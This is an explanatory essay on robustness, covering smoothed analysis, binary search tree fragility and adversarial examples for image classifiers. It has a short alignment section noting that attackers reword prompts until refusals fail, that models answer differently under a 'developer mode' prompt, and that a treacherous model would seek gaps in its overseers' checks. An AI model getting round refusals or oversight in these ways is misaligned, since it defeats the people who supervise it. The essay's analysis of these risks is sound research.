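# Does good behaviour survive small changes of input? Best-case and worst-case robustness of algorithms and learned models

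## Exact inputs, random changes and worst-case changes

Robustness is the degree to which a system still behaves well when its input changes slightly. Computer scientists study it in algorithms, where good behaviour usually means a short running time, and in learned models, where it may mean giving a correct label, answering honestly or refusing a harmful request. In both fields, a good result on one exact input does not guarantee good results on nearby inputs. Researchers can test this by changing the input at random and counting the failures, or by looking for the single change that does the most damage. The same system can do well on one test and badly on the other.

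In an invented example, a language model refuses a certain harmful request. The request has 200 near-copies, each with a typo, a stray capital or a synonym in it, and the model refuses 198 of them and answers 2. A tester who submits only the original wording records a pass. One who submits a copy picked at random sees a failure 1% of the time. An adversary who knows which two copies the model answers, and can choose what to send, succeeds every time. Someone who submits 100 independent random draws sees at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the 100 copies are all different, the probability rises to about 75%. These figures are all correct, but they measure different things, and much confusion about whether a model "is robust" comes from quoting one as if it were another.

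### Models, refusals and honesty

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software then draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so in principle the same prompt yields the same reply. At higher temperatures less likely tokens are drawn more often, and a model may refuse a request once and answer the identical request later. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) allows for this randomness by treating a model as a map from an input to a probability distribution over outputs.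 A deterministic model is the special case in which one output has all the probability.

A language model refuses when it declines a request that its developers trained it to decline. It is honest when it asserts what it represents as true, even if that is incorrect. For example, a model that has stored a wrong date and gives that date is mistaken but honest. It would be dishonest if it had stored the right date but gave a different one when the user pressed for it.

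### Failure rate and worst-case robustness

Write p(x) for the probability that the output on input x loses the good behaviour. Without randomness in the output, p(x) is 0 or 1. A perturbation δ is a small change to the input, Δ is the set of changes under consideration, and x + δ is the changed input (for text, the plus sign means making the edit). Let r be a probability distribution over Δ. The failure rate of x is

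q(x) = E[p(x + δ)], with δ drawn from r,

which is the probability that a random perturbation makes the good behaviour disappear. Worst-case robustness at x makes a demand on every member of the set:

p(x + δ) = 0 for all δ in Δ.

If all 200 copies are equally likely, the refused prompt has q(x) = 0.01 and lacks worst-case robustness. A language model that samples from its full distribution cannot strictly meet the worst-case condition, because every possible reply has some tiny probability. To make the condition achievable, one can run the model at temperature zero or require only that p stay below a threshold for every δ.

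*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) defines an adjustable standard between the two. It sets a tolerance ρ and counts an input as a failure only if q(x) exceeds ρ. The 200-copy prompt passes at ρ = 0.01 and fails at ρ = 0.005. For a finite list of text edits, each with some chance of being drawn, setting ρ to zero gives the worst-case standard. For images it gives a slightly weaker one, because a single point among infinitely many can break the behaviour without adding anything to q(x).

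The quantity 1 − q(x) has different names in the literature. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) calls it "average-case robustness", and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) calls it "probabilistic robustness". An older approach measures distance instead of counting failures. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) takes the size of the smallest change that flips a classifier's label and averages it over inputs, so a larger number means a more robust classifier.

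The failure rate depends on both the prompt and the distribution of changes. If the two bad copies contain the most common typos, and each is ten times as likely as any other copy, q(x) rises from 1% to about 9% with no change in the model. The worst-case result stays the same because it depends only on which changes are in the set Δ. This is an advantage when nobody knows how inputs will vary. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* addresses that situation with a deliberately conservative estimate.

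Choosing Δ is harder for text than for images. With an image, an experimenter can limit how much each pixel changes, but a short sentence added to a prompt may change the whole situation the prompt describes. The ICLR blog post *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* describes models that answer the same underlying question differently when the prompt puts them in a "developer mode" rather than in ordinary deployment. The experimenter has to decide, and state, whether such a change to the prompt counts as a small perturbation.

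All of this concerns changes to an input at the time of use. Noise in training data is different because the training set is the input to the learning algorithm, and the model is its output. A training method may tolerate many mislabelled examples and still produce a model that fails when its input contains a single typo.

### Two meanings of "best case"

In the analysis of algorithms, the best case is the most favourable input. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, gives the standard example of InsertionSort, which puts items into order one at a time. It takes time proportional to n on a list of n items that is already sorted, and time proportional to n² in general. MergeSort takes time proportional to n log n either way.

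People who work with language models often use "best case" to mean the most favourable output from several runs on the same input. What counts as favourable depends on who is choosing. A developer may keep the most helpful of 100 replies, while an attacker may keep the one harmful answer among 99 refusals. A good score of this kind shows that at least one sample was good, but gives no information about neighbouring inputs.

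From here on, "best case" means a favourable input, such as the sorted list or the refused prompt in its original wording. The question for each is how fast the advantage disappears as the input moves away from it. InsertionSort loses its advantage slowly, because moving one item out of place adds at most about n steps.

Worst-case analysis of an algorithm usually considers all inputs of a given size, while worst-case robustness considers only the neighbours of one input. Smoothed complexity combines an adversary with random change. The adversary chooses an input, which is then slightly perturbed at random, and the smoothed complexity is the largest expected running time the adversary can cause.

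### When to assume the worst

Camera noise and slips of the finger are not chosen to cause failures, so the relevant measure for natural errors like these is the failure rate. Roughgarden compares worst-case analysis to Murphy's Law, with an adversary picking the input to hurt the particular algorithm, and calls this way of thinking "rather paranoid and incoherent" outside security. Worst-case analysis can also be uninformative, as in his example of paging, the choice of what to keep in a computer's small fast memory. For every deterministic policy, there is a sequence of requests for which the requested data is never in fast memory, so worst-case analysis cannot tell the policies that work well in practice from those that do not. A worst-case test that every language model fails would likewise not distinguish better models from worse ones.

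Robey and colleagues also point out that training against worst-case perturbations lowers accuracy on unchanged inputs, and they argue that a few rare perturbations cause a disproportionate share of the loss. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) raise a similar objection in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They consider organisations that do face attackers, and argue that such organisations do not always need a robust model.

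A low failure rate is much less reassuring, though, when something is searching for failures. Researchers have long discussed this in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), separates several reasons for assuming the worst that he thinks people confuse. If an optimiser is working against you, he argues, it is no reassurance that only a small part of the space of possible actions is disastrous, because the optimiser will go to that part. If nothing is searching for bad cases, how common they are matters much more than whether they exist. He had confused these two situations himself. A training algorithm is not searching for treacherous models, so they matter in proportion to how often training would find them. But a treacherous model that did come out of training would look for gaps in its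 overseers' checks, so closing only some of the gaps would achieve little.

By this test, refusals need something close to the worst-case standard, because people who want a harmful answer reword and retry. For honesty, the standard depends on the user. Someone who asks a plain medical question is not searching for a phrasing that yields a falsehood, so the failure rate over ordinary phrasings describes their risk fairly well, but someone who rewords the question until the desired answer appears is searching, if only mildly. Few real searchers resemble the textbook adversary, who tries every perturbation before choosing one, and *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) describes that adversary as possibly too strong and unnatural. The number of attempts is often more informative, although the 63% in the example applies only to one prompt with a fixed failure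 rate, and failures accumulate differently across prompts of unequal difficulty.

Alignment researchers disagree most about whether the AI system itself counts as a searcher. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for bringing the habits of computer security into alignment work. An ordinarily paranoid programmer encrypts the password file. But the computer must be able to decrypt the file, so the key is stored somewhere too, and an attacker may steal it. According to the dialogue, the programmer lacks the habit of "defending against mistakes in your own assumptions rather than against external adversaries".

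*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* disputes the sceptical view that alignment has no adversary. Sceptics accept that a filter that stops 99% of attacks will stop far fewer once the attackers adapt, but they argue that a training method that works 99% of the time should go on doing so because the mathematics of training does not adapt. The rejoinder is that strong optimisation is enough to cause trouble even without an adversary. *Where does adversarial pressure come from* describes how a powerful generator of plans, working against an imperfect evaluator, will find a bad plan that satisfies the evaluator.

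The mechanism is sound, but how much it matters depends on how strong the search is and how good the evaluator is. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that capable systems with misaligned objectives turn every deployment into a worst case. It assumes the misaligned objective, which is a large part of what is in dispute. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports experiments in which models exploited loopholes in ways that look strategic rather than random. It adds that studies have not shown deployed frontier models to have durable objectives incompatible with human control. So there is good reason to expect models to find loopholes in their reward signals, but much less reason to treat every deployment as hostile.

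Some researchers also use worst-case assumptions as a method, even though they do not expect the worst to happen. Shlegeris compares them to cryptographers, who assume an eavesdropper on every line because a scheme that works despite one will also work without one. In *My research methodology* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejects any training scheme for which he can tell a plausible story of severe failure. He finds this quicker than predicting how real networks behave, since one story is enough to rule out a scheme. Many people told him that no scheme could pass this test. He put the chance of finding one at 25–50% and listed feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method.

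How high the stakes are is a separate issue from search, though writers on alignment often combine the two. High stakes determine how small q(x) has to be, but they do not by themselves create an adversary. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021) Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, and argues that average performance is then enough, because developers can keep retraining the system on its mistakes. Let D be the largest loss one decision can cause, k the delay before retraining catches up, and T the number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, relative to an aligned model, from growing faster than D·k·√T, so that the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. Mathematicians can prove such bounds for convex problems, in which every local optimum is a global one, but Christiano offers only a heuristic argument for neural networks.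 The bound is also useless if D is enormous. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) acknowledges that its argument has the same limit. The argument holds only where unacceptable harm would take many bad actions, and the paper expects that the most dangerous superhuman systems will not meet this condition.

For such systems, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a comparison with aerospace, where engineers aim for a catastrophic-failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. They treat this figure as a target for the safety argument and do not claim to have measured it. Testing alone could hardly establish a rate that low, since 95% confidence would take about three billion random trials without a failure. The paper argues that alignment researchers cannot even calculate against such a target, because they have no base rates, no stable system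 to measure and no workable list of the ways it might fail.

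## Smoothed analysis and the stability of best-case inputs, 2001 to 2007

The simplex method led computer scientists to study small random changes of input seriously. The method solves linear programs, which ask for the numbers that maximise a weighted sum under given constraints, such as a factory's best output with limited materials. George Dantzig introduced it in 1947, and it is fast in everyday use. Yet for almost every deterministic version, mathematicians have constructed linear programs that take an exponential number of steps. In *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Spielman and Teng (2001) proposed that the method is fast in practice because these slow programs depend on such precise numbers that a little random noise makes them quick to solve.

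### Expected cost around the worst input

Write C(x) for the cost of running an algorithm on input x, and consider all inputs of a given size. There are then three ways to sum up the algorithm's performance:

- worst-case complexity: max over x of C(x);
- average-case complexity: E[C(x)], where x comes from one fixed probability distribution;
- smoothed complexity: max over x of E[C(x + σ‖x‖g)], where g is a vector of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise.

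The parameter σ sets the strength of the noise relative to the size of the input, ‖x‖. Smoothed complexity becomes worst-case complexity as σ shrinks to zero, and average-case complexity when σ is so large that the noise is much larger than the input.

Favourable average-case results for the simplex method already existed in 2001, but they explained little because random linear programs have peculiar properties that real ones lack. Spielman and Teng add that a small neighbourhood of one input carries an exponentially small share of the probability in an average-case analysis. An algorithm could be slow throughout that neighbourhood with little effect on the average.

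Spielman and Teng's theorem shows that, for any linear program an adversary picks, a version of the simplex method solves the perturbed program in expected time polynomial in n, d and 1/σ. Let S be the smoothed complexity, and count a run as a failure if it takes more than B steps. By Markov's inequality, the fraction of noisy copies of x that fail, q(x), is at most S/B for every input x. If B is 1,000 times S, at most one noisy copy in 1,000 fails. In a survey with the same title, Spielman and Teng describe this as good performance on "almost all inputs in every small neighborhood". The slow inputs still exist, and an adversary who could choose the last digits after the noise was added would still find them.

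The proof is long, but its idea is geometric. The constraints define a many-sided solid in d dimensions, and the best solution lies at one of its corners. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, improving the sum at each step. Spielman and Teng analysed a variant that follows the outline of the solid's shadow on a plane. This outline is a polygon, and the method takes no more steps than the polygon has corners. The turning angles of a convex polygon add up to 360 degrees, so a polygon with very many corners must have many that are almost flat. After a random perturbation, most corners turn by at least some minimum angle, so the polygon cannot have very many corners.

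A polynomial bound can still be huge. The survey bounds the expected number of corners in the shadow by 58,888,678·n·d³/σ⁶. For 100 constraints in three dimensions, with the strongest noise the theorem allows, this is about 3 × 10¹⁷, although such a solid has at most 196 corners. The first bound on the running time was of order n⁸⁶d⁵⁵/σ³⁰, which grows by a factor of about a billion when the noise σ is halved. Manthey and Röglin remark in *Smoothed Analysis*, a short introduction to the field, that the field's results are often more qualitative than quantitative. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025) proves a bound of order d^(11/4)·log(n)^(7/4)/√σ, which grows by a factor of only 1.41 when σ is halved, and a lower bound that depends on σ in almost the same way.

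The noise in these theorems may not resemble the noise in real data. Spielman and Teng argue that real data comes from measurements, whose last digits are unreliable. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) objects that the linear programs in these theorems differ from practical ones in several important ways, so smoothed analysis does not completely explain the simplex method's speed. One difference is that the data in large practical programs consists mostly of zeros, which Gaussian noise turns into other numbers. The noise also has to be large enough, since Spielman and Teng note that exponentially small perturbations leave the known slow examples as slow as before.

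### The reversed question

Smoothed analysis starts from a bad input and measures how much noise improves it. Manthey and Reischuk (2006), in *Smoothed Analysis of Binary Search Trees*, explicitly posed the opposite question: given a good or even a best-case input, how much can a slight perturbation increase the cost? (The question already appears in the abstract of the September 2005 revision of their report.)

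Smoothed complexity puts an upper bound on an algorithm's expected running time near every input, including the inputs it solves quickly. A linear program that the simplex method solves in a few steps therefore cannot become exponentially slow on average when its data is slightly noisy. But the bound may be far above the running time on the original input, and then it does not determine how much slower, up to that bound, a perturbation can make the algorithm.

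Manthey and Reischuk studied the question on binary search trees, which programs use to store items for quick look-up. The first item inserted becomes the root. Each later item starts at the root and goes left if it is smaller than the item it meets, or right if it is larger, until it reaches an empty place. The height of the tree is the number of items on the longest path down from the root, and it limits how long a search can take. The height depends on the order of insertion. The sorted order 1, 2, 3, …, n produces a chain of height n, while the order 4, 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 7 produces a balanced tree of height 3, with 4 at the top, 2 and 6 below it, and the odd numbers at the bottom.

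A second quantity, the number of left-to-right maxima, is easier to calculate. A left-to-right maximum is an item larger than everything before it. In 4, 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 7 these are 4, 6 and 7. They are the items on the path that turns right at every step, so their number cannot exceed the height.

All three of the perturbations that Manthey and Reischuk consider begin by marking each position independently with probability p.

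- A partial permutation shuffles the marked items among the marked positions.
- A partial alteration replaces each marked item with a random number from the same range.
- A partial deletion removes the marked items.

For example, a partial permutation that marks the first, fifth, sixth and eighth positions of the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 4, 6, 8 may produce 4, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 6, 1. The binary search tree built by inserting the numbers in order then has height 4 instead of 6.

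Their main theorems concern bad inputs. For any fixed p strictly between 0 and 1 and all sufficiently large n, the expected height after a partial permutation or alteration is at most

6.7·(1 − p)·√(n/p)

for every starting sequence, and at least

0.8·(1 − p)·√(n/p)

for the sorted one. Take a million items and p = 0.1. The sorted sequence starts with a height of 1,000,000. After the perturbation, the two formulas put its expected height between about 2,300 and 19,100. Simulations with up to 500,000 items led Manthey and Reischuk to conjecture that the true constant for the sorted sequence is about 1.8, which would make the height about 5,100. For a completely random order the expected height grows like 4.3 ln n, or about 60 here. Moving a tenth of the items therefore removes at least 98% of the height and still leaves a tree dozens of times taller than a random one. (The theorems do not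 specify how large n must be, so the figures for a million items are an illustration.)

The square root comes from how long a chain of neighbouring values can grow before an item breaks it. A chain breaks when an item from the middle of the range arrives early and sends the smaller values to one side and the larger ones to the other. For k consecutive values, the chance that no marked item among them lands in the first k positions is roughly exp(−k²p/n). This chance is substantial while k is below √(n/p) and negligible once k is several times larger, so chains can reach about that length. The factor 1 − p appears because only the unmarked items keep their old order.

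Partial deletion does not help a sorted sequence, because the remaining items are still sorted. If each of a million items is deleted with probability p = 0.1, the expected height of the binary search tree is 900,000. Manthey and Reischuk included deletion mainly because it makes the reversed question easy to analyse.

### How a balanced tree loses its balance

The good inputs in the theorem are the orders that generalise 4, 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 7. The order with k levels starts with the middle value 2^(k−1), followed by the order with k − 1 levels, and then that same order with 2^(k−1) added to every item. One level gives 1, two levels give 2, 1, 3, and three levels give the seven-item order above. With k levels there are n = 2^k − 1 items. The number of left-to-right maxima is k, and so is the height of the tree, which is the lowest possible for that many items.

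Deleting the 4 from the seven-item order leaves 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 7. The left-to-right maxima are now 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the height is 4. While the 4 was in front, it kept 2 and 3 from counting as maxima. Without it, the maxima of the left half count, and so do those of the right half, which comes later but has only larger items.

Theorem 8.1 expresses this observation as a formula with two cases, where L(k) is the expected number of left-to-right maxima after a partial deletion of the k-level order.

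- With probability 1 − p the first item survives. It counts as one maximum, it hides the whole left half, and the right half contributes L(k−1) on average. The total is 1 + L(k−1).
- With probability p the first item disappears. Both halves now contribute, and the total is 2L(k−1).

Weighting the cases by their probabilities gives

L(k) = (1 − p)(1 + L(k−1)) + p·2L(k−1) = (1 + p)·L(k−1) + (1 − p).

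With a single item, L(1) = 1 − p, the probability that the item survives. Applying the rule repeatedly produces a geometric series:

L(k) = (1 − p)·[1 + (1 + p) + (1 + p)² + … + (1 + p)^(k−1)] = ((1 − p)/p)·((1 + p)^k − 1).

Since k = log₂(n + 1), the term (1 + p)^k equals (n + 1)^(log₂(1 + p)). So for any fixed p, however small, a quantity that was logarithmic in n becomes a power of n. The expected height is at least L(k), so it grows at least as fast. Manthey and Reischuk call this an exponential increase, which is correct asymptotically.

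For a tree with k = 20 levels, or 1,048,575 items, the formula gives these values:

| Deletion probability p | Expected left-to-right maxima | Power of n in the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | none (logarithmic) |
| 0.01 | 21.8 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 51.5 | 0.138 |
| 0.5 | 3,324 | 0.585 |

An input can be asymptotically fragile yet barely change at any size a computer will handle. Deleting 1% of a million items adds fewer than two maxima to the original 20. For small p the formula is close to k + p·k(k − 3)/2, so the increase grows with the square of the number of levels k, but k grows very slowly with n. At p = 0.01 the count does not double until the tree has 129 levels, which takes about 7 × 10³⁸ items. With seven items and p = 0.1 the expected count falls slightly, from 3 to 2.979, because deletion removes some maxima too.

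The height is somewhat more sensitive than the table suggests, because it depends on the longest branch anywhere in the tree, whereas the left-to-right maxima lie on one particular branch. In a 20-level tree, deleting one item whose subtree has h levels, counting its own, lengthens the longest branch to 18 + h levels. The top eight levels contain 255 items, each with at least 13 levels in its subtree. At p = 0.01 the chance of deleting at least one of them is 92%, so a height above 30 is likely. That is an increase of more than 50%, compared with 9% for the maxima.

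An adversary can do far more damage to the same tree than random deletion. Suppose it may delete 1,023 items, about 0.1% of the total, and chooses the top ten levels. The remaining items form 1,024 balanced trees of ten levels each, inserted in increasing order, which link into a structure with 10,240 left-to-right maxima. Random deletion at p = 0.001 removes about the same number of items but leaves an expected 20.2 maxima. It does less damage because almost all the items in a balanced tree lie near the bottom, where losing one matters little.

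Asymptotic fragility is not always so mild in practice, though. Manthey and Reischuk also describe sequences with a single left-to-right maximum, made by putting the largest item in front of a bad sequence. Take n, 1, 2, …, n − 1 with a million items. At p = 0.1 there is a 10% chance of deleting the first item, which leaves about 900,000 maxima, so the expected number rises from 1 to about 90,000. Even at p = 0.01 it rises to about 9,900. One item keeps all the others from being maxima, while in the balanced order this protection is spread over many levels. Both examples are fragile as n grows, and the difference between them only becomes clear when actual values of n and p are put into the formula. At p = 0.1, the sequence with the largest item in front still has exactly one maximum in nine cases out of ten. With a failure threshold of, say, 100 maxima, q(x) is therefore 0.1, and the expected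 number of 90,000 is far from the result in either case.

### Padding: from deletion to the other perturbations

Deletion shortens the input, so it is arguably not a small change of the same input. Manthey and Reischuk therefore extend the result to partial permutations and alterations, which keep the length the same. They pad a sequence of n items, the head, with a long tail of larger numbers, ordered so that the tail forms a low tree of its own. The total length is about p·n².

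Under a partial permutation, about pn of the head's items are marked, and each moves to a random marked position in the whole sequence. The tail is so long that, on average, only about one of them lands back in the head. With a constant probability, roughly 37%, none does, and the original items left in the head then look exactly as they would after a partial deletion. Large numbers from the tail fill the vacated places, but they are bigger than everything that belongs in the head, so they can only lengthen the path on the far right. The expected height after the permutation is therefore at least a constant fraction of the expected height after deletion. Alterations work in the same way, because a random replacement is very unlikely to fall within the head's small range of values.

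The drawback is that padding makes the sequence much longer. Squaring the number of items halves the power of n in the growth rate, but this does not affect the asymptotic result that the height of the padded sequence goes from logarithmic to some positive power of n. At practical sizes, however, the guarantee is too weak to show that the height increases. For k = 20 and p = 0.1, the padded sequence has about 110 billion items and an unperturbed height of 57. Combining the 37% with the 51.5 from the table guarantees an expected height of only about 19 after the permutation. The true expected height is surely larger, but the proof does not establish by how much.

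### How many good inputs are fragile?

Theorem 8.1 shows that some best-case inputs are fragile, but it covers only one carefully chosen family of orders and leaves open whether most good inputs are fragile. For partial permutations, a short argument suggests that most good inputs are stable. Shuffling some items of a completely random order gives another completely random order, so the expected height after the perturbation, averaged over all starting orders, is the same as before, about 4.3 ln n. By Markov's inequality, the share of starting orders whose expected height after the perturbation exceeds any fixed positive power of n therefore shrinks to zero as n grows. Nearly all orders are also good inputs to begin with, because the height of a random tree is rarely far from its average.

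This argument does not cover the orders that produce perfectly balanced trees, because they make up a vanishing share of all orders. Whether these best cases are more fragile than ordinary good ones remains open, and they could be. This matters most to someone who has optimised an input. The padded sequences of the previous section are just as rare.

Stability also depends on whether one counts rounds or comparisons. Quicksort, a common sorting algorithm, compares all items with the first one, splits them into a group of smaller items and a group of larger ones, and repeats the process within each group. The number of rounds equals the height of the corresponding search tree, while the number of comparisons depends on the sum of the depths of all the items. *On Smoothed Analysis of Quicksort and Hoare's Find* (Fouz, Kufleitner and colleagues, 2009) lists an earlier result by Banderier, Beier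 and Mehlhorn that, after a partial permutation, quicksort makes at most on the order of (n/p)·log n comparisons in expectation, whatever the starting sequence. Even on its best inputs, it needs on the order of n log n. So for a fixed p, the perturbation can increase the expected number of comparisons on a good input by at most a constant factor, although it makes the tree much higher for the padded sequences.

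### Later work and the word "fragile"

Few papers seem to have followed up the reversed question directly. Fouz and colleagues studied quicksort and a related selection algorithm, but their bounds are for the sequence an adversary would choose. Bläser and Manthey (2012), in *Smoothed Complexity Theory*, defined a class of problems that some algorithm solves efficiently around every input, so their definition also depends on the worst neighbourhood. Manthey and Röglin's introduction does not return to the question either. A similar question reappears in research on learning algorithms that require noise-free data and on algorithms that rely on predictions, where a guarantee may hold only at zero error.

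The word "fragile" did spread, but mostly with the opposite meaning. In this literature it usually describes a lower bound, a proof that some input forces every algorithm to be slow. In *Smoothed Analysis of Dynamic Networks*, Dinitz, Fineman and colleagues (2015) asked whether such proofs survive small random changes in networks whose connections keep shifting. They found the known bound for random walks extremely fragile, the one for flooding (passing a message to every neighbour) moderately fragile, and the one for aggregation extremely robust. *Smoothed Analysis of Information Spreading in Dynamic Networks* (2022) cites the simplex result as evidence that the exponential lower bound was fragile. *Smoothed analysis for graph isomorphism* (2024) applies the word to individual inputs on which a standard method for comparing networks performs poorly. Flipping each possible connection with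 probability about (log n)/n is enough to make the method succeed with high probability.

When small changes to the input defeat a lower bound, the hard cases are unlikely to occur by accident, but a best case that is equally fragile is a problem for anyone who relies on it. Neither kind of fragility implies the other, though both occur in search trees, where shuffling a few items greatly improves a sorted insertion order and makes some balanced orders worse.

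Research on lower bounds has also measured how much noise it takes to make a hard input easier. Dey, Dufoulon and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothed Analysis for Distributed MIS*, consider a network of n computers that must select a group in which no two are directly connected, while every computer outside the group is connected to at least one inside it. In the worst case this takes on the order of log n/log log n rounds of communication. If each possible connection flips with probability β·(ln n)/n, for a sufficiently large constant β, an algorithm finishes in about √(log n) rounds, whatever the original network. But if the probability is below ½·(ln n)/n by a constant factor, some networks still take as long as the worst case.

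## Image classifiers: steady under noise, wrong nearby, 2013 to 2022

An adversary who chooses which items to delete from a balanced search tree does far more damage than random deletion of the same number. Image classifiers have the same weakness in a more extreme form. A classifier can label almost every noisy copy of a photograph correctly and still mislabel a copy that looks identical to the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such copies for deep neural networks and named them adversarial examples. (A neural network computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic, using numerical weights that a training algorithm has fitted to examples.)

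A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the image, measured by Euclidean length, that would make the network output that label. The exact answer is too hard to compute, so they used an optimisation method that balances the size of the change against the network's loss, which measures how far the output is from the chosen label. The search succeeded for every image and every network they tried. For AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, the average change was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 levels a pixel can take.

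Much larger random changes caused few errors. The clearest comparison uses two small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on the training images, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4% to 5% of them. Chosen changes with an average size of about 0.06 caused errors on every image. Even at a noise level of 1, where a person can hardly read the digits, the classifier got about half of them right.

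Some of the chosen changes also fooled networks they were not made for. When Szegedy and colleagues altered images to fool one of the two small networks and showed them to the other, it mislabelled 20% of them. Changes also carried over between networks trained on separate halves of the data. An attacker can therefore prepare a change on one network and use it against another.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling is unlikely to hit. The claim about random sampling has held up well. But "pockets" suggests small, isolated holes in an otherwise correct region, and later measurements mostly support a simpler picture.

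### Why a chosen change beats a random one

The first explanations blamed the networks' nonlinearity, or overfitting (matching the training data too closely). In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that the main cause is that networks behave too much like linear functions.

Linearity alone can make a classifier far more sensitive to chosen changes than to random ones. Suppose a toy classifier multiplies each of d brightness values by +1 or −1, adds the results and chooses the label by the sign of the total. An adversary who can move every value by a small amount ε moves each one in the harmful direction, and the total changes by dε. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by only about √d·ε. A common input size for photographs is 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, so d = 150,528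 and √d is about 388. The chosen change then moves the total about 388 times as far as a typical random change of the same size.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a theorem comparing how large random and adversarial changes to an image must be to change its label. Let D be the distance from the image to the classifier's decision boundary, where the label changes. An adversary can move the image straight to the boundary with a change of length D. A random direction points almost entirely along the boundary. The squares of a unit vector's d components add up to 1, so its component towards the boundary is typically about 1/√d, and a random change must have a length of about √d·D to reach the boundary.

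An adversary who can combine only k randomly chosen directions, but may pick the best combination, needs a change of length about √(d/k)·D to alter the label. Here d is the number of dimensions and D is the length an unrestricted adversary needs. If k is 1% of d, the change needs to be only about ten times as long as D. Noise that is almost entirely random can therefore still cause misclassification if an adversary controls a small part of it. In one demonstration, the permitted changes were combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", scattered over the picture at different sizes. The search found a combination too faint to see that made the network label the picture a pineapple.

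For nonlinear classifiers, the theorem requires a nearly flat boundary. How flat depends on k. For a purely random direction, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 5d times the distance D, or about 750,000 times D for the photographs above. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure the curvature directly and estimated it only on two-dimensional slices. Their estimates satisfied the much weaker condition for an adversary limited to one-thousandth of the dimensions.

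The direct tests are better evidence. They measured the change a restricted adversary needed on four networks, with 1,000 images each, and divided it by the predicted √(d/k)·D. With k at 1% of d, the average ratios were between 1.04 and 1.10, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse and correlated noise, and again found that the bounds accurately predicted how image networks behaved.

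### From a failure rate to a distance

The same geometry makes it possible to estimate how close the nearest error is from the failure rate under noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, began with the case in which the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Add independent Gaussian noise of scale s to every brightness value of an image x. The noise moves the image towards the boundary by s·z, where z is a standard normal random number, whatever the dimension. The noisy copy is an error if s·z exceeds the distance D. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal number is below t. The failure rate is then

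q = Φ(−D/s), so D = −s·Φ⁻¹(q).

This formula does not include the dimension d, but the typical distance between the noisy copies and the original depends on it. That distance is s√d, or 388s for a photograph with 150,528 values.

| Failure rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33s | 167 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09s | 126 |
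| 1 in a million | 4.75s | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00s | 65 |

Cutting the failure rate from one in 100 to one in a million only about doubles the distance to the nearest error. A classifier whose errors fill a half-space can classify a million noisy copies of an image correctly, on average, before it gets one wrong, even though its nearest error is 82 times closer to the image than those copies are.

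To test this on real networks, Ford and colleagues found, for each test image, the noise scale at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the image slightly in the direction that most increases the loss while keeping the total change within a limit. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (a much larger collection in 1,000 classes), most images lay near the line that the formula predicts. In many two-dimensional slices, the error region also looked like a half-space, and one connected region contained both the errors found by noise and those found by search. Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are no closer than one would expect from the failure rates under noise.

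That is good evidence for ordinary networks, but no guarantee for an individual image. With noise of scale 0.08 added to copies of one panda photograph, the network labelled 0.1% of them "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the formula's distance.

### When the errors do not fill a half-space

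A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to error regions of any shape, but it concerns the noisy copies and not the original image. If the failure rate q is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −s·Φ⁻¹(q), with equality for a half-space. More generally, the share of noisy copies that lie within a distance t of an error is at least

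Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + t/s).

If a classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, at least half of the copies are within 2.33s of an error, and at least 99% are within 4.65s. This holds for every classifier, regardless of its design or training.

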